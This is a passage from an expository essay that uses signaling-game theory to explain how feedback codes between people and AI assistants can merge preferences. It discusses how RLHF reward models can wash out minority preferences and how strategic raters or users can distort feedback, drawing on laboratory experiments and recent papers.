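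Suppose a person wants C. She draws from the urn for rating 1, and if the ball is marked C, she presses 1. Otherwise she tries the urn for rating 2, then the one for rating 3. If she draws no C ball, she presses nothing and the round ends. The assistant goes through its possible behaviors in the same way. If rating 2 has mostly succeeded for B, its urn holds mostly B balls, so a person who wants C will usually pass over it and try rating 3. A rating that succeeds for one preference now becomes less available to the others.

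Shearer states that this model always converges to a signaling system, for any number of states and any frequencies. The published proof assumes that the urns settle down, and it gives the last step only for two states. The simulations support the wider claim. In one five-state game with frequencies from 1 to 32 percent, 99.1 percent of 10,000 runs had passed 99.9 percent success after ten million rounds.

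At the start, though, a person with three equally filled urns would press nothing in 8 rounds out of 27. The model also requires both sides to consider options in a fixed order. Laboratory evidence suggests that people follow a different rule.

### How people learn a code

Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, had people play these games for money. Each of the 16 sessions had twelve participants, six as senders and six as receivers. In every round, the computer paired each sender with a random receiver. The sender saw a symbol and chose a signal, and the receiver saw the signal and chose a symbol. Both then learned whether the two symbols matched. Cochran and Barrett used abstract symbols and shuffled the order of the buttons so that participants had no prior reason to prefer one code over another. Games usually lasted 60 rounds, and participants earned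 $4 for a success and $1 for a failure in two randomly chosen rounds of each game.

| States and acts | Signals | Sessions that came close to the best possible code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 of 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 of 12 |

When people succeeded, they did so about a hundred times faster than simulated urn learners. They were also much more likely to repeat a choice after its first success. An urn learner that starts with two balls and gains one repeats the successful choice two thirds of the time. In the game with two states and two signals, 90 percent of human senders and 92 percent of human receivers repeated it. With six signals, 83 percent of human senders did, compared with the 29 percent expected from urn learning. Yet most people gave up a choice after a few failures in a row, however well it had worked before.

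Cochran and Barrett conclude that win-stay/lose-shift with inertia describes most participants best. In the two-signal sessions, excluding the one that failed to reach a convention, simulated players with an inertia of 2 matched people's success rates over eight times more closely than urn learners did. But a version of urn learning with larger rewards and some punishment would also have fitted better than the plain one. Participants varied a lot. Three senders never changed their first choices, and one explained that she had left the learning to the receivers.

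Many participants did more than shift at random. A sender who gave up on a signal tended to choose one she wasn't using for anything else, and some senders swapped two signals to keep them distinct. This directly remedies pooling, since a sender who notices that she presses 2 for both B and C can look for a button she isn't using.

But these games don't show whether people escape the trap in the running example, because partial pooling with as many signals as states needs at least three of each, and Cochran and Barrett did not test a game with three states and three signals. Bruner and colleagues did, with a similar design, and found that groups were less likely to reach a clear code with three states than with two. They also mention an earlier experiment in which people quickly reached signaling systems in such games, but those players could see the complete history of play and had signals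 that suggested their own meanings. A shared record may help people reach a clear code as much as a better learning rule would, and an assistant could easily keep such a record.

### What the better rules cost

Learners that drop failing choices also drop good ones that fail by accident. Suppose the person and the assistant have a perfect code with three ratings, she hits the wrong button in one press out of ten, and both use win-stay/lose-randomize. After a slip, both happen to pick their old choices again with probability 1/9, so the code breaks after about 11 rounds on average. With an inertia of 2, breaking the code takes two failures in a row for the same preference or the same rating, which happens roughly every 60 rounds. With an inertia of 3, the code lasts several hundred rounds. The slips would barely affect urn learners, because a failure leaves their urns unchanged.

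It would help if learners adjusted how many failures they tolerate before changing the code, and people seem to do this. Participants in the experiments tended to tolerate more failures in later rounds, when they had more to lose by changing. A person who notices her own mistake also has no reason to attribute the failure to the code.

Missing feedback is harder to deal with. An urn learner only needs to know about successes. If the person confirms one success in five, it learns about five times more slowly, but it learns the same things. An assistant that shifts after failures has to tell a failure from silence. If it treats silence as failure, then at the same confirmation rate any three rounds in a row will all look like failures about half the time, even when its code is perfect (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If it ignores silence, it depends on people to report what went wrong. Someone who presses thumbs-up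 when she is pleased and otherwise closes the window never gives it a reason to shift. A rule that relies on punishment has the same problem.

The convergence proofs also require both sides to use the same kind of learning rule. A real product is more likely to pair a person who shifts after a few failures with an assistant that accumulates rewards like an urn learner, and the proofs don't cover that combination.

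Finally, a rule that never settles on a pooling code won't do so even when pooling is the best option. With three states and two signals, all 200 of Barrett's simulated pairs of urn learners approached the best possible success rate, two thirds. Players who shift after failures never settle, because every code keeps producing failures. Only a quarter of Cochran and Barrett's sessions came close to the best rate in this game, and extending it to 90 rounds made no difference. Some participants said afterward that they had just guessed throughout. The three sessions that did well were the ones that played this game last, after nearly perfect results in two other games. Those players may have realized that two signals could not distinguish three states and that an occasional failure was no reason to change.

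## Why rare preferences are merged first

In most of the examples so far, people wanted A, B and C equally often. When some preferences are rarer than others, pooling becomes more likely, and the people with rare preferences usually bear the loss.

### How a common preference crowds out the others

Suppose people want short answers (A) 80 percent of the time, and B and C 10 percent of the time each. An assistant that ignores the ratings and always writes short answers succeeds 80 percent of the time.

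Urn learning can drift toward this behavior within a few rounds. If the first six successes are all for A, two with each rating, each of the assistant's urns then holds three balls marked A, one marked B and one marked C. A person who wants A now gets it 60 percent of the time, while a person who wants B gets it 20 percent of the time whatever she presses, down from 33. Overall success still rises from 33 to 52 percent. In the next round, the pair is 24 times as likely to add a ball for A (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) as one for B (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

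It is also hard to make a rating signal B again. Suppose everyone who wants B presses 3, and so does a share *s* of the people who want A. People who want A then press 3 in 0.8*s* of all rounds, and people who want B press it in 0.1 of all rounds. The assistant gains by responding to 3 with B only if *s* is below one eighth. If A and B were equally common, it would gain for any *s* below 1.

Barrett ran the three-state game a hundred times for each of several sets of frequencies, with a million rounds per run. The table shows how many runs ended in each way, with the success rate in brackets.

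| Frequencies | All three states served | One state lost | Two states lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92 | 8 (0.67) | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 | 31 (0.7) | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 | 58 (0.75) | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 | 80 (0.8) | 8 (0.6) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 63 (0.9) | 37 (0.8) |

Whenever one state was more common than the others, every run served it. The runs don't prove that these pairs would never improve.

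### What the average hides

In the last row of the table, the worst runs succeeded 80 percent of the time, more often than partial pooling does when frequencies are equal. But the pairs in these runs communicate nothing, since the assistant would do the same without any ratings.

We can measure the loss in bits. If the three possible preferences have frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the person's preference contains 0.92 bits of information. The table gives the results for four codes.

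| Code | Bits conveyed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each preference has its own rating | 0.92 | 1 |
| B and C share a rating | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| A and C share a rating | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| All three share a rating | 0 | 0.8 |

The two middle codes succeed equally often, so we can't tell from Barrett's success rates which one his pairs learned. The difference matters to a person who wants C. If she shares a rating with B, the rating shows that she wants a long answer, and the assistant has an obvious reason to ask about sources. If she shares one with A, eight out of nine people who give that rating want a short answer, and a question would annoy most of them.

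### When experimenting helps

Skyrms's *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* describes the same problem in populations. There are two states, and one comes up 90 percent of the time. Half the senders always send one signal and half always send the other. The receivers ignore the signals and always choose the act for the common state, so everyone succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a few senders start to signal the state, they neither gain nor lose. But if a few receivers start to act on the signals, they succeed only half the time and die out, because nearly all the signals they see are unrelated to the state.

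Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, add a small amount of mutation to such a game. Senders mutate at rate ε and receivers at rate δ, and *p* is the frequency of the common state. Mutation again leaves only a single resting point for pooling, which attracts nearby populations if

δ/ε < 2(2*p* − 1)² / (1 − 2*p* + 2*p*²).

If the ratio is higher, the point is unstable, and simulations suggest that almost every population then comes close to a signaling system. The formula gives these thresholds:

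| Frequency of the common state | Receivers' mutation rate, relative to senders', needed to escape pooling |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 1.06 |
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 99% | 1.96 |

With equal mutation rates, pooling becomes stable once the common state's frequency passes about 79 percent. If receivers mutate at least twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable however rare the other state is. Receivers that try new responses give senders a reason to signal the state, while senders who press at random make the signals less useful to receivers. For a writing assistant, this suggests the software should experiment more than the person does. The result assumes large populations and small mutation rates, though, so it can't be used to choose exact rates.

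### How stakes change which preferences merge

The *p* in this formula can also reflect how much each state matters. Hofbauer and Huttegger give each state a weight that combines its frequency with the importance of communicating it. If a state occurs 10 percent of the time but a success in it is worth nine times as much as a success in the other state, the two weights are equal and *p* is one half. With equal mutation rates, a success worth 2.5 times as much is enough to make pooling unstable. Skyrms gives the example of predators, which may be rare but are too dangerous to ignore.

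This only helps if the rewards the players learn from reflect the stakes. In urn learning, a success with a rare but important preference would have to add several balls instead of one. An ordinary thumbs-up counts the same from a person who needed a recipe without nuts to avoid an allergic reaction as from one who just liked the recipe.

Stakes also affect how the receiver should respond when several preferences share a signal. *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world* (Donaldson, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2007) studies games in which some mistakes are worse than others. The best response to a shared signal is the act with the highest average payoff over the states that share it, weighted by their frequencies. Suppose 90 percent of the people who share a signal can eat anything and 10 percent are allergic to nuts. A recipe with nuts is worth 1 to the first group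 and −5 to the second, while one without nuts is worth 0.9 to the first and 1 to the second. The recipe with nuts averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the one without averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91, so the receiver should choose the one without, which gives each person in the majority only 0.1 less.

Donaldson and colleagues were mainly interested in animal alarm calls, which often use a few signals for many kinds of predator. They found that stable codes tend to group states that require similar responses. For example, birds called southern lapwings give the same aerial alarm for several kinds of hawk but ignore a similar-looking species that eats only fish.

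But high stakes do not guarantee protection from merging. In one of their examples, three states are equally likely, there are only two signals, and the payoffs are as follows.

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If states 1 and 2 share a signal, the receiver responds to it with act 1 and to the other signal with act 3, for an average payoff of (7 + 4 + 10)/3 = 7. If states 2 and 3 share a signal, the receiver responds to it with act 2, and the average is (7 + 6 + 5)/3 = 6. The payoff in state 3, where the most is at stake, is then 5 instead of 10. This second code is also stable, because a receiver who switched from act 2 to act 3 would gain 5 in state 3 but lose 6 in state 2, and a sender who used the other signal in state 3 would get nothing.

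### Minority preferences in pooled feedback

When developers train one reward model on many people's choices, a rare preference is usually one that few people hold. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but isn't given to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and harms the others a great deal.

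Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But users prefer the response without it in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model gives the response that mentions it a lower score. Collecting more comparisons from the same population only makes this result more certain.

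When there are more than two answers, the majority's favorite does not always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual fitting method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers P, Q, R from best to worst and the other 40 percent rank them Q, R, P. P beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. Q beats P 40 percent of the time and always beats R, so it averages 70 percent and gets the highest score, although most people rank P first.

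No set of scores can reproduce these pooled choices. Q always beats R, so Q needs a much higher score than R, but P beats both equally often, so Q and R need the same score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a kind of model can fit every individual's choices without fitting the whole population's. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person such a reward model describes a "mythical user."

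### From a majority to a single answer

Even with an accurate reward model, training can remove a minority preference from a language model's answers. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with caveats. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a language model that only maximizes reward will always give the majority's answer in such a case. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can soften this effect but does not in general restore the 60/40 split.

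The 2024 paper proposes training the model to match the raters' split instead. This would spread the dissatisfaction across both groups, but it would also increase the total. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer direct answers. A model that is direct 60 percent of the time, without knowing whom it is talking to, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of people on average, compared with 60 percent for one that is always direct. Matching makes more sense when the aim is to represent a range of opinions than when each person wants one suitable answer.

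Training a model to match the whole distribution of answers can also be hard. Some training methods sample a group of answers to the same request and reward each for doing better than the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that a standard method of this kind pushes the model toward the majority answer even when the reward is meant to make it match the whole distribution, and gives a correction.

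A model that always follows the majority can leave most people dissatisfied with something. If people split 60/40 on each of directness, formality and detail, and the three preferences are independent, the model suits only 0.6³ ≈ 22 percent of them in all three respects.

### What reward models do to minorities

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models predict the choices of people with rare preferences. In one of their datasets, each user prefers one of five styles. Two are common, with 60 and 25 percent of users, and three are rare, with 5 percent each. The table shows how often several methods predicted which of two answers a user would choose.

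| Method | Users with common styles | Users with rare styles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| VPL (personalized) | 77.2% | 30.9% |
| GPO (personalized) | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| P-RLHF (personalized) | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Extra weight on rare styles | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 78.7% | 74.5% |

The standard model's overall accuracy of 71.7 percent hides the difference between groups. Guessing would get 50 percent right, so a score of 31.5 percent means the model applies the majority's taste to people who often want the opposite. Two of the three personalized methods, which give the reward model information about the user, hardly help. PAFO trains a separate model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate them all. It needs the group labels only during training. Zhao and colleagues made the population unbalanced on purpose, so these figures don't measure the gap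 in real products.

Group size alone does not explain how well existing reward models represent a group's opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven openly available reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The order of agreement with the groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models agreed best with people from the South and people with less formal education. The measure compares distributions of opinion, so a model with no strong leanings can appear to represent a group well if the group's members disagree among themselves.

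Averages can also hide disagreement between groups of raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two pools of raters often disagreed about the same items but produced identical rankings of six AI models. It attributes much of the match between the rankings to the small number of models, since the same disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

A minority preference is often hard to tell from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies online posts that three people each judged as hateful, offensive or neither. A person outvoted by the other two may have a different standard or may have misread the post. The paper's results suggest that training on majority votes makes models overconfident about disputed posts, but the paper presents the same effect in reward models only as a hypothesis.

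### Where the parallel with signaling games fails

In Barrett's game, a rare preference gets lost because two players learn a code that has no signal for it, but pooled feedback can lose one even when each person's signals are clear. A student who needs the Pell Grant chooses the answer that mentions it, and her preference is lost when the developers combine her choice with everyone else's without recording whose it was. Zhao and colleagues' results support this, because better methods recovered much of the minority's preferences from the same kind of data.

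The remedies therefore differ. A pair stuck in a pooling code has to change both the sender's signals and the receiver's responses, whereas a developer can start recording who made each choice without asking anyone to signal differently. Luck also matters less for reward models. With the same frequencies, some of Barrett's pairs lost one rare state and others lost two, while a reward model fitted to enough data from the same population will always rank the answers the same way.

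Developers don't always know which differences between raters to record. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They trained it on a mixture of comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The answers themselves explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 percent for the helpfulness data alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone. The model's scores could therefore be used to detect that information was missing.

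They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts. A version of the new model that rated each answer by the bottom of its range of scores did so for 13 percent, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 for the standard model. This works well for avoiding harm, but we can't tell from a wide range of scores which people want which answer.

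Giving each user a separate assistant would stop other people's preferences from outweighing her own, but her frequent requests can still crowd out her rare ones. If she wants short answers on most days and sources once a month, her assistant has very few chances to learn what she means when she asks for sources.

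## When the person and the receiver want different things

In Lewis's game, the person and the assistant succeed or fail together, so she never has a reason to mislead it. Real receivers often have different aims from hers. A company may want to use less computing time on her question than she would like, and a video service may want her to watch more than she would choose to. If she knows this, she may distort her feedback, and a receiver that expects distortion will trust the feedback less.

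### How exaggeration limits a code

Suppose a chatbot has a slider on which users show how much effort, θ, their question needs, from 0 to 1. All levels of need are equally likely. The company wants to spend exactly θ. The user doesn't pay for the effort, so she wants θ + *b*, where *b* is her bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the effort spent and the effort it wanted. Moving the slider is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly affect either side's loss or commit anyone to anything.

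If *b* is 0.1, honest reporting can't last. A user with a need of 0.5 would set the slider to 0.6 if the company took her setting at face value. If the company then subtracted 0.1 from every setting, she would set it to 0.7.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium such a sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the intervals for this case. The company responds to each interval with its midpoint. A user exactly on a boundary must like the two neighboring responses equally, since otherwise people just to one side of her would want to switch. If *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are successive boundaries, the user at *t*₁ wants *t*₁ + *b*, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

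*t*₁ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2]

This simplifies to *t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to

Nℓ + 4*b* × (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)*b* = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two intervals. The first interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. Users with a need below 0.3 get an effort of 0.15, and everyone else gets 0.65. The user at the boundary wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both efforts. The code carries 0.88 bits, the entropy of a 30/70 split.

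| Bias | Most intervals possible | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |

More signals don't raise these figures. A slider with a hundred positions could carry 6.64 bits if the two sides wanted the same thing, but with a bias of 0.1 it carries at most 0.88 bits. Wolitzky's proof shows that any two responses that occur in equilibrium must be some minimum distance apart, which in this game is 2*b*, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Any further signals lead to the same responses as existing ones.

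Both sides are worse off as a result. Under the two-interval code, the average loss is 0.031 for the company and 0.041 for the user. If she always told the truth and the company believed her, the losses would be 0 and 0.01. Before she knows what she will ask, she would gladly promise to be honest, but once she has a question, she does better by exaggerating.

### Why this merging is harder to leave

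The common-interest trap isn't strict, because people who want A can switch between two synonyms without doing worse, so chance can lead to a better code. When interests conflict, merging can be strict. If the slider has only two positions, every user except one exactly at 0.3 does worse by choosing the other position, and the company does worse by choosing any other response.

Repeated adjustment also corrects small departures from equilibrium. Suppose users start by splitting at 0.5, and the company responds with 0.25 and 0.75. A user with a need of 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so she chooses the upper position. Once every user who prefers the upper position has chosen it, the boundary is at 0.4. The company then adjusts its responses to 0.2 and 0.7, which moves the boundary to 0.35, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 0.3. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively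 Stable Cheap Talk*, shows that, under some conditions, exactly one equilibrium of such a game is stable under repeated best responses. If the sender's bias is upward, that equilibrium has the largest possible number of responses, so this kind of adjustment leads to as fine a code as the conflict allows.

A spare signal doesn't help either. In an example adapted from Wolitzky, users need 0, 4, 8 or 12 minutes of computing time, and each wants 3 minutes more than she needs. An honest code fails because a user who needs 0 minutes would claim to need 4, which gets her within 1 minute of the 3 she wants instead of leaving her 3 short.

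Now suppose 10 percent of users need 0 minutes, 40 percent need 4, 10 percent need 8 and 40 percent need 12. Users who need 0 or 4 minutes send one signal and get 3.2 minutes, the average need in that group. Those who need 8 or 12 send another and get 11.2. The user with the most reason to switch needs 4 minutes and wants 7. The first response is 3.8 minutes from what she wants and the second is 4.2, so she keeps sending the first signal.

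Suppose both sides agree that a third, unused signal will mean "exactly 4 minutes." The first signal now reveals a need of 0, so the company gives no time in response. But users who need 0 minutes want 3, so they start sending the new signal too, and it comes to mean "0 or 4." Changing both rules on the same day would have permanently fixed the code in the common-interest trap, but here the improvement doesn't last.

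If users wanted only 1 extra minute, they would do best to report their needs honestly, because claiming the next level would give them 3 minutes too many instead of 1 too few. This depends on needs coming in separate steps, so that nobody can exaggerate by just a little.

The most direct remedy is to reduce the conflict. If the user also received half of the company's gains and losses, her ideal would move from θ + 0.1 to θ + 0.067, which is enough to allow a third interval and raise the information from 0.88 to 1.23 bits. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, study this kind of sharing when the sender can commit in advance to how often it will give the advice that is best for the receiver. If the sender's share of the receiver's reward is large enough, its best policy is to always give that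 advice. However, a sender that sets the terms learns to take much of the receiver's gain.

### Which equilibria learning algorithms reach

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tests how four standard learning algorithms behave when the two players can have different payoffs. Its main games have two states, two signals and two acts. Three of the algorithms shift each player's probabilities toward the choices with higher current payoffs, and one of these, the optimistic version, also takes an extra step to anticipate the next change. The fourth, PPO, which developers have also used for RLHF, learns from sampled rounds of play. Each algorithm ran 50 times from random starting points and 50 times from points near a chosen equilibrium. The table shows how often the runs ended at an equilibrium.

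| Equilibria of the game | Three gradient algorithms | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling | 100% | 98–100% |
| Pooling and separating | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 48–84% | 88–98% |
| One partly pooling, with random choices | 100% for the optimistic version, otherwise 0% | 0% |

The algorithms converged to a strict pooling equilibrium about as reliably as to a separating one. When a game had both, the starting point determined which one they reached. Better optimization therefore doesn't protect against pooling when the payoffs support it.

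The proofs cover less than the simulations. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that when every signal is in use, an equilibrium is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. An equilibrium is variationally stable if, from any nearby point, the changes that would raise the players' payoffs lead, on balance, back to it. Two known families of algorithms are certain to converge to such an equilibrium if they start close enough. The partial pooling code for three preferences uses all its ratings but isn't strict, so it has no such guarantee, although populations can still linger near it.

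The theorem doesn't cover strict pooling. In a strict equilibrium the sender uses a single signal for each state, and these games have equally many states and signals, so if two states share a signal, at least one signal goes unused. The evidence for convergence to strict pooling comes from simulations, as do all the PPO results in the table.

The pooling games also differ in how much they resemble feedback. In the games with a single pooling equilibrium, the sender earns 2 for sending one signal and 0.5 for the other, whatever the receiver does, so it unsurprisingly learns to send the same signal every time. The game with several pooling equilibria is closer to a rating button, because the choice of signal doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. The sender wants the receiver to act as the receiver would without any information. Among the pooling games, the algorithms were least reliable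 in this one.

### Where feedback involves a conflict

A person who rates her own assistant mostly shares its intended goals, so Lewis's signaling game remains a fair model. Conflict arises when many people's ratings train one model and each person wants it to suit her, when a user deals with a platform that has its own aims, or when a rater fears the party she is rating.

Fear can make a person's ratings completely uninformative. Suppose an employee rates an AI tool that her manager chose, and the manager can see her ratings. If she wants to seem satisfied whatever she thinks, the manager learns nothing from her approval. Wolitzky notes that when the receiver chooses between two acts and the sender always wants the same one, talk is uninformative in every equilibrium. If one rating led to that act more often than another, everyone would give it. This is one source of rating inflation, in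 which nearly all scores end up near the top. Hiding the ratings from the manager would remove the conflict, but using a finer scale would not.

### Raters who want to sway a shared model

Raters of a shared model can gain by misreporting even if they are all well informed. In the earlier Borda count example, 60 percent of people rank three answers P, Q, R and the rest rank them Q, R, P, and Q wins with an average of 70 percent against 60 for P. But people in the majority can pretend to prefer R to Q. If a share *s* of all raters does this, Q's average falls to 70 percent minus half of *s*, so P wins once more than a fifth of all raters misreport. The winner changes even though nobody's preferences have changed and the reward model has fitted its data correctly.

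*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. Each rater has her own reward function, a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and the developers want the highest average reward across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. The paper shows that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets the result she wants by exaggerating how much she cares about a feature that matters to nobody.

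Requiring a method to be strategyproof can also greatly reduce the average reward. In the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, where *k* is the number of raters, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater does badly if the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options does badly if both are nearly worthless to everyone.

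Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that uses medians. Suppose four raters want answers of 300 words and a fifth wants 500. If the system averages their requests, the fifth rater can get 500 words by asking for 1,300. If it takes the median, she gets 300 whatever she asks for. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates.

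This method avoids the worst-case result by adding assumptions, mainly that the system can vary the average level of each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The guaranteed limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. One part of the bound on lost reward also grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

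A median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the median weight on mentioning the grant is negative, although mentioning it is better on average. The guarantee that the method approaches the best policy can't hold for a population that lopsided.

These are worst cases. To exploit them, a rater needs some idea of what the other raters will report and how the developers will combine the reports. A contractor who labels a few hundred comparisons for an unnamed company knows neither. An organized group that shares a strong opinion about a public chatbot is a more plausible threat.

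### Users who steer their recommendations

Users of recommendation services can experiment more easily, since they see what happens after they click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people change their behavior to shape later recommendations. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, some were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told neither. The player actually chose songs at random throughout.

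People who believed that likes counted most gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time counted most. The listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer than people given no information, although its instructions didn't mention likes. Apparently, people in that group assumed at first that likes matter, then dropped that assumption when told that listening time counted most.

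Expecting recommendations also added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 other clicks on the player. Participants who expected recommendations spent less time on each song, as if giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

In a survey afterward, Cen and colleagues asked whether people try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in daily life. They had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions. On average, it classified 47 percent as clearly strategic, 28 percent as not strategic and the rest as unclear, but the shares varied widely between sessions.

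The answers show that strategic feedback doesn't always involve a conflict. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. She was teaching, like the pedagogic senders described earlier, and a decoder that accounted for this would serve her better. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they expected too many similar ones to follow, and some used private browsing or several accounts. One reversed his likes and dislikes to stop YouTube from pigeonholing him, which would mislead any decoder that assumes they reflect his tastes.

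A platform can easily misread the result. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm and sees more clicks on "like." Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may like them less and click more to steer the algorithm elsewhere. We can't infer from the experiment how often this happens, because the researchers told participants what the algorithm responded to, while real users have to guess. The experiment also didn't test whether steering gets people better recommendations.

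### When a ranking is credible and a rating is not

A sender who always wants to make a good impression can sometimes still say which of two things is better. Wolitzky presents an argument for this that the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh developed in papers from 2007 and 2010. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the seller knows the values of the goods, and she earns the same from selling either.

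If the seller rates a good, she will always call it excellent, so the buyer ignores her and buys with probability 1/2. If she only says which of two goods is better, she has no reason to lie, because either answer is equally likely to lead to a sale. The buyer can believe her and expects the better good to be worth 2/3, so the probability of a sale rises to 2/3. The comparison gives the buyer one bit of information that ratings could not, and both sides gain from it.

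The same reasoning applies to the employee whose manager reads her feedback. She may not dare to say the tool is poor, but if it produces two summaries, she can say which she prefers. This is an argument for pairwise comparisons even if people use rating scales consistently.

The general theorem requires the state to have at least two dimensions, such as the quality of each summary, and every combination of values to be possible. The receiver's response must equal the average state given the message. The sender's payoff must depend only on that response, not on the truth, and must vary continuously with it. Some informative equilibrium then exists, but it need not be a plain ranking. If the seller earned a higher commission on the first good, she would be tempted to recommend it every time. A comparison would stay credible only if she earned the same from either statement, for instance because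 she named the second good only when it was better by some margin. The buyer would then expect more of the second good when she named it and buy it more often, which would make up for the lower commission.

Credibility here depends on the seller being exactly indifferent between messages, which is the argument's weak point. She reports truthfully although she gains nothing by it, and as Wolitzky points out, even a slight private preference about what the buyer does might determine her message instead. An employee who helped to write the instructions for one of the two summaries has such a preference. The seller's indifference also means that the equilibrium isn't strict, so the 2026 convergence theorem gives no reason to expect learners to settle on it.

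### People who tell the truth anyway

All these limits assume that people misreport whenever they would gain by it, but often they don't. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) reviews laboratory experiments on Crawford and Sobel's game. People conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receiver's, but frequently more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

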